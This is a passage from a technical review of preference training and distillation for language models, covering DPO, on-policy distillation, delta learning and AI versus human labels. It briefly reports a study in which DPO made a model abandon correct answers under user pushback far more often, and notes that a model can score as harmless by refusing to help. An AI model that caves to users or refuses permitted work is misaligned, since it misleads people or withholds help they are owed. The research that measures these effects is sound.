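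However, copying a strong model won't necessarily work better. Sharma and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee the best student, and that GPT-4 might not rank its own answers highest. A teacher can also be too strong for its student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe experiments in which a better teacher improved a student of fixed size up to a point, then made it worse. Those experiments concerned pre-training, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning on a few thousand answers.

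A teacher may not pass on everything, even to a student of its own size. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 23.15% after training. When that model taught a fresh copy of the initial model, the copy reached only 19.44%. The copy learned from scores on its own attempts, a method described below, rather than from example answers.

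### A simulation with 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues tested the same idea in a larger toy problem, a bandit, in which a learner makes one choice and receives one reward. It had 100 actions, each standing for a possible answer. The teacher's choices clustered around the 80th percentile of reward and the student's around the 40th.

For imitation, the student learned to reproduce 500,000 actions drawn from the teacher. For preference training, 500,000 pairs of actions were drawn from the student, labelled using the true reward, and used to fit a reward function with the Bradley-Terry model. The best student was then computed exactly from the reweighting formula, with $\beta = 0.1$.

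Preference training improved the student, but its average reward remained well below that of imitation. The student produced no high-quality answers, so the pairs contained none to reinforce. The simulation favoured preference training more than real experiments do, since its labels came from the true reward and its optimisation was exact. But Sharma and colleagues chose the size of the gap between teacher and student, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how often.

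The gain depends strongly on how varied the student's answers are. Suppose the student's probabilities form a bell curve over answers ranked by quality, with a standard deviation of $s$ ranks, and the reward rises by $k$ with each rank. The reweighting formula then moves the curve up by $s^2k/\beta$ ranks. If rewards run evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, a standard deviation of 5 ranks gives a rise of 2.5 ranks, and a standard deviation of 10 gives a rise of 10. Moving from the 40th percentile to the 80th requires a standard deviation of about 20. These figures illustrate the formula and don't come from the simulation.

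Sharma and colleagues expect preference training to win if the student's samples include answers better than the teacher's usual ones. They add that preference training tends to make a student's answers less varied than imitation does, and that whether this helps depends on the test. For example, the teacher in the three-answer example averages 0.70 by alternating between 0.5 and 0.9, so it wins half the time against a rival that always scores 0.6. A student that always scored 0.7 would have the same average but win every time. AlpacaEval reports win rates, so it can reward consistency that doesn't raise the average score.

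In the bandit simulation, the student wrote both answers in each pair, but in the main experiments the teacher wrote one of them. This difference probably matters little to the argument when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, since the pairs still contained nothing written by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, so a shortage of good answers can't explain why preference training added so little. A likelier explanation is that a strong model's own answers already reflect many of its preferences.

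### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels than the other base models did. Its own answers may have been too poor to learn from, or the model may have been unable to benefit from preference training. Training it on a better model's samples would help test this, because it should improve if a shortage of good samples were the only problem.

Sharma and colleagues therefore trained Llama 7B on preferences over answers from Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on preferences over answers from Llama 7B. Both models had first learned from GPT-3.5's example answers. The table gives the resulting win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

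| Student | Preferences over Llama 7B's answers | Preferences over Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Training on Mistral's better answers instead of Llama's raised the win rate by 2.6 points for either student, about the size of the standard error on such a difference. Switching the student from Llama to Mistral raised it by 23.5 points with either dataset.

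The 23.5-point gap overstates how differently the two models responded to preference training, because Mistral was probably ahead before that training. If Mistral started at about 57%, as its reported gain from DPO suggests, it still gained about 12 points from preferences over Llama's answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to improve may depend on its internal representations. DPO trains a student to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and some base models may turn that skill into better writing more easily than others. They didn't examine the representations to test this hypothesis.

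The reweighting formula suggests another explanation. The labelled pairs determine the estimated reward, but that reward reweights the student's own probabilities. Mistral could have learned from Llama's answers what GPT-4 prefers and then applied that to its own, better range of answers. Llama could have learned the same preferences from Mistral's answers but had a worse range of answers to apply them to. If so, the student's range of answers still limits the gain, but the quality of the samples in the dataset is a poor measure of that range. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it used only two models, both with 7 billion parameters.

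### Scoring the student's own attempts token by token

Imitation has a weakness that preference training avoids. An example answer shows how the teacher continues from its own earlier words, so if the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's fourth line no longer fits. Song and Zheng trace the problem to older work on imitating experts, which found that small errors can accumulate. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple it.

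On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and a stronger model score every token of it. The literature calls the stronger model the teacher, although it writes no example answers. In the version that Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, describe, token $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \log p_T(i) - \log p_S(i)$$

where $p_T(i)$ and $p_S(i)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1.

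The method evaluates the student's own attempts, as preference training does. It also uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token, as imitation can, so the student gets a signal at every token instead of one label for a whole answer.

How far distillation escapes the limits of reweighting the student's own outputs depends on how much of the teacher's output it uses. When the teacher scores only the token that the student chose, a negative score makes that token less likely without showing which token would be better. Song and Zheng explain that the lost probability goes mainly to tokens the student already favoured, so a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes gains little. If training instead compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, the student also learns what the teacher would have written at that point. Both versions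 need the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary, which excludes teachers that supply only text.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tested whether on-policy training matters when the teacher stays the same. The teacher was the student model itself with an expert demonstration added to its prompt. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's samples, matching the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of its outputs, and on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation did best, so teacher quality couldn't account for the whole gain. The comparison used only one task, learning to use tools.

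### Distilled RL and the teacher's own score

A student that copies its teacher perfectly can only equal it. The broad student in the three-answer example outperformed its teacher because it learned from a reward which of the teacher's answers to avoid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a teacher's scores with such a reward in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

The starting point was a standard form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program checks each one. Each answer gets a score relative to the group, called its advantage, which is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. If all eight answers are wrong, the advantages are zero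 and the student learns nothing from the problem.

Distilled RL uses the teacher to divide the credit within each correct answer. The steps are as follows.

1. For each token, divide the teacher's probability by the student's.
2. Limit the ratio to between 1/3 and 3, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate.
3. Divide every ratio by the geometric mean of the ratios in that answer.
4. Multiply the answer's advantage by the result at each token.

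For instance, ratios of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 3, 1 and 0.5 after the second step and about 2.6, 0.9 and 0.4 after the third. The token the teacher favours most gets six times the credit of the one it favours least. Wrong answers keep their ordinary penalty, because multiplying a penalty by the teacher's ratio would punish the student most for the tokens the teacher favours. When Wang and colleagues removed this exception, one student's average score fell by 8.81 points.

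The main teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, already trained with GRPO on the same training problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of three smaller students across ten mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.33 | 39.86 | 31.70 |
| On-policy distillation | 55.97 | 44.81 | 35.27 |
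| GRPO without a teacher | 57.40 | 44.76 | 36.86 |
| Distilled RL | 58.96 | 46.50 | 40.00 |
| Teacher's own score | 58.98 | 58.98 | 58.98 |

The largest student roughly matched its teacher. It scored higher on five of the ten benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on four, but the differences were too small and mixed to say that it passed the teacher. The two smaller students remained 12 and 19 points behind. With a different teacher, Nemotron-7B, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 40.30 and the teacher scored 58.40. Song and Zheng report a similar pattern for another method that mixes teacher scores with checked outcomes. Students could pass teachers of their own size, but a student smaller than its teacher stayed below it.

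The teacher contributed only part of these gains. GRPO without a teacher took Qwen3-4B from 46.33 to 57.40, or 88% of the improvement that Distilled RL achieved. The reward came from checking the final answer against the known solution, so the student received information that didn't come from any model's judgment. The result therefore doesn't show that a student can match a strong model by learning from that model's judgments alone.

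A separate experiment showed that the scores carried information from the teacher. Wang and colleagues built a teacher from the student itself, changing only how random its choices were, to push the student towards a chosen level of randomness. Students trained with Distilled RL or on-policy distillation moved towards that level, while students trained with GRPO alone did not. The checked reward did not measure randomness, so the change must have come through the teacher's probabilities.

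The teacher's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its student learned. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of the Qwen3-8B teacher to reason more briefly. It scored 58.92, almost the same as the original, but Qwen3-4B reached only 56.88 after learning from this version, below the 57.40 it reached with no teacher. They suggest that a small student can't easily reproduce a compressed line of reasoning. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) reports a related finding from an experiment that replaced single tokens in a student's answers with a teacher's preferred token and let the student finish. At random positions, a copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter student with access to extra information made more helpful replacements than an outside teacher with 4 billion parameters.

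### Removing the teacher's scores

The gain from on-policy distillation might come from the teacher's knowledge or from a side effect of the training procedure. Ding and Zhang separated these possibilities by removing parts of the teacher's contribution. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning turned off.

Researchers checked whether the teacher's scores pointed in the right direction. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from the student and looked at the scores on the tokens of the final result. A score was wrong if it was positive for an incorrect result or negative for a correct one. A teacher with 4 billion parameters gave wrong scores 30.6% of the time. A teacher with 235 billion parameters did so 50.6% of the time, because it gave negative scores to nearly all the student's results, correct or not.

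The scoring errors made little difference to training. Students trained only on answers with wrong scores reached about the same accuracy as students trained only on the other answers or on all of them. Training on only the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability worked about as well as training on every token.

Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave each of those unlikely tokens a fixed score of −0.5. The student improved steadily and performed comparably to one trained with a 4-billion-parameter teacher's real scores. With a fixed score of +0.2, training collapsed within 40 steps and the student produced near-empty or garbled answers. When they increased the penalty where the student was more uncertain, the student reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, against 35.13% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

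In this setting, much of the gain came from making the student less likely to write tokens that it already considered unlikely, a reweighting that uses no judge. The student's answers also grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so part of the improvement may be a return to the long reasoning that had been switched off at the start. The accuracy figures are rough, with a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone, because the test had only 30 problems with four attempts at each.

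Song and Zheng describe a second result of this kind, from self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can see a worked solution. Students often improved most when the teacher saw the solution to an unrelated mathematics problem instead of the matching one. Showing the teacher trivial text instead didn't work, so the content mattered in some way, but the gain didn't depend on the teacher knowing the answer.

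Whether training can do without a teacher depends on what replaces it. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes a method that scores each token by how far the student has moved from its base model and uses a teacher to decide which of those scores to apply. Without the teacher, the student solved no problems on any of six tasks, and all 10,560 of its answers were between 5 and 13 tokens long. The scores had reinforced every departure from the base model, including a drift towards very short answers.

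A teacher's answers are also hard to replace when the student lacks a fact. Training can measure the difference between teacher and student in two directions. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, so it penalises the student for missing the teacher's answers, and imitating the teacher's samples minimises it on average. Reverse KL, which is common in on-policy distillation, averages over what the student writes. In the three-answer example, the good answer contributes 4.26 to the narrow student's forward KL but less than 0.001 in absolute value to its reverse KL, because that student almost never gives it.

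Song and Zheng report experiments on artificial tasks in which a student model had to look up facts and combine them. The student learned new facts better with forward KL than with reverse KL, whether the student or the teacher had written the preceding text. Training on the student's own text improved its multi-step answers with either measure. With reverse KL, the student learned to combine facts more readily than it learned facts it lacked at the start.

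## Strong models as authors of the answers being ranked

Many "AI feedback" datasets contain a strong model's text as well as its judgments, so part of the gain from training on them can come from imitating that text.

### The imitation inside the DPO loss

For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l) - s_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

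Here $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in parameters that most quickly raises the quantity after it. The term for the chosen answer $y_w$ is the step that supervised fine-tuning would take on that answer. The term for the rejected answer $y_l$ has a minus sign, so it lowers that answer's probability.

The weight $w$ starts at one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to one tenth only when the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A 300-token chosen answer reaches that factor if each of its tokens becomes about 8% more probable and the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

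The link to imitation is tightest when one model, C, writes every chosen answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. The label then records only who wrote which answer. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that each model writes $y$. Given two answers in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the one from C:

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

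This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use the same reward to predict what a student picks up from its data. With this reward, the formula for the best student becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

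Suppose the student wrote the rejected answers itself, so that $p_R = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta = 1$, everything cancels except $p_C$, and the best student is a perfect copy of the model that wrote the chosen answers. Training the student to imitate those answers has the same target. Real training runs use a much smaller $\beta$, so the best student is no longer a copy of C but exaggerates the ways C differs from the original student.

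The formula may also explain why Sharma and colleagues found so little gain from pairing GPT-4's answers with those of a student that GPT-4 had already taught. The two models' answers were similar, so the ratio was close to one and the student had little left to learn from the pairs.

Data from a critic that chooses among several models' answers is less extreme, because no model's answers always win. But a strong model's answers still win more often than they lose, so some of the same effect remains.

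### Whose answers go into the pairs

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, both answers come from the supervised student, so the label is the only new information in the pair.

They also used pairs whose answers came from another model. One of their datasets held 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, with answers from a large model that they couldn't identify. They first fine-tuned their student on the chosen answers alone, to make it more likely to produce text like that in the pairs, and then ran DPO.

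NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a recipe between these two cases. Randomly chosen intermediate versions of the model wrote answers to each prompt. To make harder pairs, NVIDIA also sampled repeatedly from the best version at the time. Programs checked the answers to math problems and to instructions with a testable format. A reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples ranked most of the rest.

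The models that wrote the answers were therefore mostly related to the student. At the start of the project, though, an outside model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote both the example answers and the preference data. The model trained on that data outperformed Mixtral and wrote the data for the next round.

During DPO, NVIDIA saw the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fall together, even when the chosen answers were good. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it still improves if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Two answers to one prompt also share enough wording that lowering the probability of one can lower the other's. So the imitation term in the DPO step doesn't guarantee that the student ends up more likely to write the chosen text.

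To fix this, NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the chosen answers, partly because the pairs didn't come from the model that DPO started from. NVIDIA also filtered the data so that this loss would apply only to good answers. The DPO stage then had little effect. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 87.9 to 88.5, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.99 to 7.90.

A later method that also uses the size of the reward gap between the two answers produced larger gains. Its first round raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 61.7% to 78.2%. That round kept the supervised loss at a lower weight, so we can't tell from the published scores how much the model learned by imitation and how much by comparison.

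### Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone

A simple control can separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of imitating good answers. One copy of the student trains with DPO on the pairs, and another trains with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, so only the DPO copy sees the rejected answers. If the two copies perform equally well, the comparisons added nothing beyond imitation.

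Even with this control, a win for DPO shows that the student learned something from the contrast between the answers, but that contrast may reflect which models wrote them more than how well the critic judged them.

Rafailov and colleagues ran this control in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts. A model similar to the student had written the summaries, and people had labelled the pairs. With GPT-4 as evaluator, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. Fine-tuning the student on the chosen summaries did not improve it significantly.

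This is to be expected when no stronger model wrote the answers. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the better of two samples is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean, even with perfect labels, so copying such answers can't improve a student much. DPO's gain in this experiment must have come from the comparisons, which is good evidence that preference training can do more than teach imitation.

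*Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) studies language models that read text aloud by predicting tokens that stand for sound. These models sometimes fall silent or repeat a syllable. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled several recordings, transcribed them with speech-recognition software and kept the one whose transcript best matched the text. They trained one copy of the model on these best recordings alone and another with DPO on pairs of a best and a rejected recording. The two copies tied.

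On difficult prompts, the original model failed 19.9% of the time. Supervised training cut the rate to 9.6% (15 failures in 156 recordings) and DPO cut it to 8.3% (13 in 156). The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so the 1.3-point gap is no evidence that either method is better. The test is also too small to show that the methods are equal, since DPO's true advantage could be more than 7 points.

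Three features of the study limit how far its result applies to chat models. The student generated all the recordings, so the result doesn't bear on text from a stronger author. The labels came from a check against a known transcript, which is closer to grading a sum than to judging an essay. The fault was obvious and easy to avoid, so one good recording may contain nearly everything the student needs, whereas the difference between two decent chat answers is subtler. The study does show that a comparison can be redundant even when the student generated both answers, though Asaria and colleagues trained each version only once.

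### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs of weak answers can be useful preference data, so the benefit of AI preference data doesn't come only from imitating strong models. The paper hypothesizes that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when both are no better than what it already writes. In that case, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer should fail to help, while preference training should lift the student above the chosen answer's level.

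The formula for two fixed authors predicts this. Suppose a student uses bulleted lists in 80% of its answers, the author of the chosen answers does so in 60%, and the author of the rejected answers in 30%. Imitating the chosen author would bring the student down to 60%. Preference training instead moves the student in the direction of the difference between the two authors, whatever its starting point. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the student's odds of using a list by 3.5, which raises the student's rate to 93%.

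Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a trivial quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their student, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 headings | None | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 headings | None | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
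| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

A student trained on pairs that preferred three headings to two put a heading on nearly every word. The direction of the preference determined the result, and pairs without a difference had almost no effect. The experiment also shows that a student can overshoot badly when the data doesn't indicate where to stop.

The next experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the same 50,000 prompts. The larger model was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised training on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

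Geng and colleagues then turned to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024 with far stronger supervision. It uses answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the same prompts and the same student, an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished its supervised stage. They replaced the large models with two small models of different sizes from one family, and instead of using GPT-4o's scoring, they always marked the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, and the student started at 57.2.

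| Author of chosen answers | Author of rejected answers | Chosen author's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3 pool, scored by GPT-4o | Tülu 3 pool, scored by GPT-4o | Not applicable | 63.0 |

The best pair of weak models matched the expensive recipe. When GPT-4o relabelled the answer pairs from the two Qwen models, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's answer was always preferred. In this setting, knowing which model wrote each answer was as useful as GPT-4o's judgment.

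Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, is weaker than the student on average but not on every benchmark. It scored 63.1 on a competition mathematics benchmark where the student scored 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 on that test could be partly due to imitation. Imitation is less likely to explain the gain in instruction-following, where the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0.

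The control supports the same conclusion. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the student on answers from Qwen models of several sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. This helped only when the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model worked better than supervised training on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. One reason may be that the student had already been trained on answers written by people and by GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from imitating more answers.

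### A proof for a simpler learner

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, a model that answers yes or no according to which side of a boundary an input falls on. Each classifier is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the perfect direction, $\theta^*$. The student trains to prefer the answers of a weak classifier, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$.

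When the two weak classifiers agree, the same answer is both raised and lowered, which cancels out, so the student learns only from their disagreements. The student's average update over all inputs is along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, with both directions scaled to length one. Each classifier's direction points partly towards the truth and partly towards its own errors. The better classifier's direction points more towards the truth, so subtracting the worse one leaves a step in the right direction, however poor both are.

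The subtraction also leaves a mixture of their errors, which does harm if it lines up with the student's errors. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two weak classifiers make with $\theta^*$, and $N$ for the overlap between the student's errors and that mixture. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

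For a student with 80% accuracy and weak classifiers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the condition holds if $N$ is below about 0.12. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so $N$ is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of this strength would work. Training must also stop in time, because a student that keeps moving along $\theta_c - \theta_r$ eventually points only in that direction.

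The proof depends on the errors being unrelated. Language models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another, so their errors are probably related.

### Where the delta stops helping

In experiments on language models, the gains have limits that the proof doesn't predict. Geng and colleagues trained the same student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Using a stronger model to write the chosen answers also stopped helping much once that model was as good as the student.

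Two pairings made the student worse than it was without preference training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected answers in one pairing, and a 14-billion-parameter model wrote them in the other. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the student's own that training taught it to avoid good behaviour. They leave open what, besides size, makes a difference between chosen and rejected answers useful.

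Delta learning refutes the idea that preference training only imitates the chosen text. But its gains came without a critic, so they are not evidence of the critic's value in a comparison of AI and human feedback.

### Open recipes that adopted it

*Olmo 3* (December 2025) adopts delta learning by name and describes preference training as a way to add capability beyond what supervised fine-tuning can. In the lopsided pairs described earlier, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues report that the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter chat model combined 125,000 of these pairs with 125,000 conventional ones, in which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers among answers from a pool of 23 open models, plus 10,000 longer conversations.

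The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a second adoption of the *Olmo 3* pairs, this time for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. DPO initially left the model less accurate than it was after the supervised stage, though the same recipe did not reduce accuracy in an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, DPO improved the quality of the answers without harming reasoning. Without that diagnosis, a reader could easily have blamed the preference data for the drop.

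Both recipes took from delta learning the contrast between stronger and weaker answers, but kept a strong model to write the chosen ones. They are evidence that a wide gap between the models writing the answers is useful in practice, but neither tests whether weak chosen answers would be enough.

### What else the student learns from the authors

A gap between two authors includes everything that distinguishes them, and quality is only part of that. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured the rest. If the chosen author uses some formatting feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected author in a share $p_r$, then a guesser who looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with probability

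$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one author uses hash-mark headings in 70% of its answers and the other in 20%, someone guessing which of them wrote an answer can be right 75% of the time from the headings alone. More data from the same two authors doesn't weaken this cue.

Curci and colleagues found such cues in real answer pairs. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases. For another pair of models, a simple classifier that used only formatting had an 83% chance of scoring a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, and for one pair it was 100%. Students learned to rank these answer pairs much more accurately than answer pairs from a mixed pool, but students trained on them did worse on benchmarks.

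A student with 1 billion parameters gained 4.80 points on average from the original dataset, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. When Curci and colleagues regenerated the answers with one pair of models at a time, the same student lost 0.14 points on average across the pairs. Other students, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with the regenerated answers than with the original dataset.

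This conflicts with the Tülu 3 result, and the two studies can't resolve the conflict because they used different authors and mostly different students. Geng and colleagues had already found that some gaps do harm. A reasonable reading is that a single pair of authors can match judged data, but not reliably.

Curci and colleagues also tried pairs from nine authors without a judge, ranking the authors by benchmark score. This beat the average single pair for three of four students, but all four remained well below the results from the judged data. Since the nine authors were roughly the same as in the original dataset, the remaining gap suggests that the judge's choices on individual prompts helped.

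*More is Less* (2025) examines the pitfalls of using preference data from several models in safety training. It compares DPO on pairs that the student wrote itself with DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from GPT-4o, larger models, a group of peers or human choices. It then measures how often attackers can get the trained model to give harmful answers.

Blank and colleagues studied a subtler side effect, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then raised one of 11 objections to each answer, such as a claim that an expert disagrees. The 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after its supervised stage and 32% of the time after DPO.

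The students gave in mainly because of which models wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and a student trained only on pairs of their answers gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates, much as the two-author formula suggests. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged raised the rate by less than half as much as the full dataset did.

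Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. A user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and none of those showed a model caving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, so most of the increase came from the contrast between the two authors.

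## Human and AI labels on the same answers

A student model learns a lot from whoever wrote its training answers, so a fair comparison of human and AI labels has to use the same answers for both. One way is to have a model relabel pairs of answers that people have already labelled. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this with three public datasets and found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones, or better. The study, first released in 2023, is still a standard reference. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites it for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost.

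### Relabelling public preference data

One dataset, from OpenAI, contained about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The other two, from Anthropic, each contained more than 40,000 conversations with two possible replies from an AI assistant. Human annotators had picked the more helpful reply in one set and the safer reply in the other.

The critic was PaLM 2 Large, and the student was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model from the same Google family. For summarisation, the student first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their posts. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues started from a version of the student that could already follow general instructions and gave it no supervised training on the task. These starting models served as the baselines.

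PaLM 2 Large read each pair with instructions for judging it and answered "1" or "2". The label was the probability the model gave to each answer, so it could be a split such as 60% to 40%. Language models tend to favour one position, so Lee and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Even PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs.

They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the baseline by reinforcement learning. The student wrote its own answers during this stage, so PaLM 2 Large could influence the student only through its judgments.

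The two conditions still differed in small ways. The human labels were all-or-nothing, while the AI labels were graded, which gave the reward model more information per pair. A language model also helped choose which version of each trained student to test by comparing each version's answers with the baseline's. If these differences mattered, they probably helped the student trained on AI labels.

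### Two students that raters liked equally

Human raters ranked the models' answers to test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won.

| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels is statistically significant. A p-value that Lee and colleagues report for two other win rates implies a standard error of roughly 1 point, so a 50% result is consistent with a true advantage of only 2 or 3 points for either student. Adjusting for summary length lowers the students' win rates over the baseline to 59% and 61%, which are still close.

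On the harmlessness data, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the student trained on AI labels, 76% from the student trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. This is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better. But a model can score well on this measure by refusing to help.

The students' equal win rates are surprising, because the AI labels disagreed with the human ones fairly often. Lee and colleagues tested the reward models that the students learned from, measuring how often each one picked the answer that annotators had preferred on held-out pairs. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with the annotators 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%.

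One likely reason is that the held-back labels came from the same annotators as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on them partly by learning those annotators' habits, which may not help a student please the different people who later rated it. Reward model accuracy also didn't predict which student raters would prefer when Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the critic. The more detailed prompt gave labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%) but a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). Raters preferred the student trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

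### The missing student

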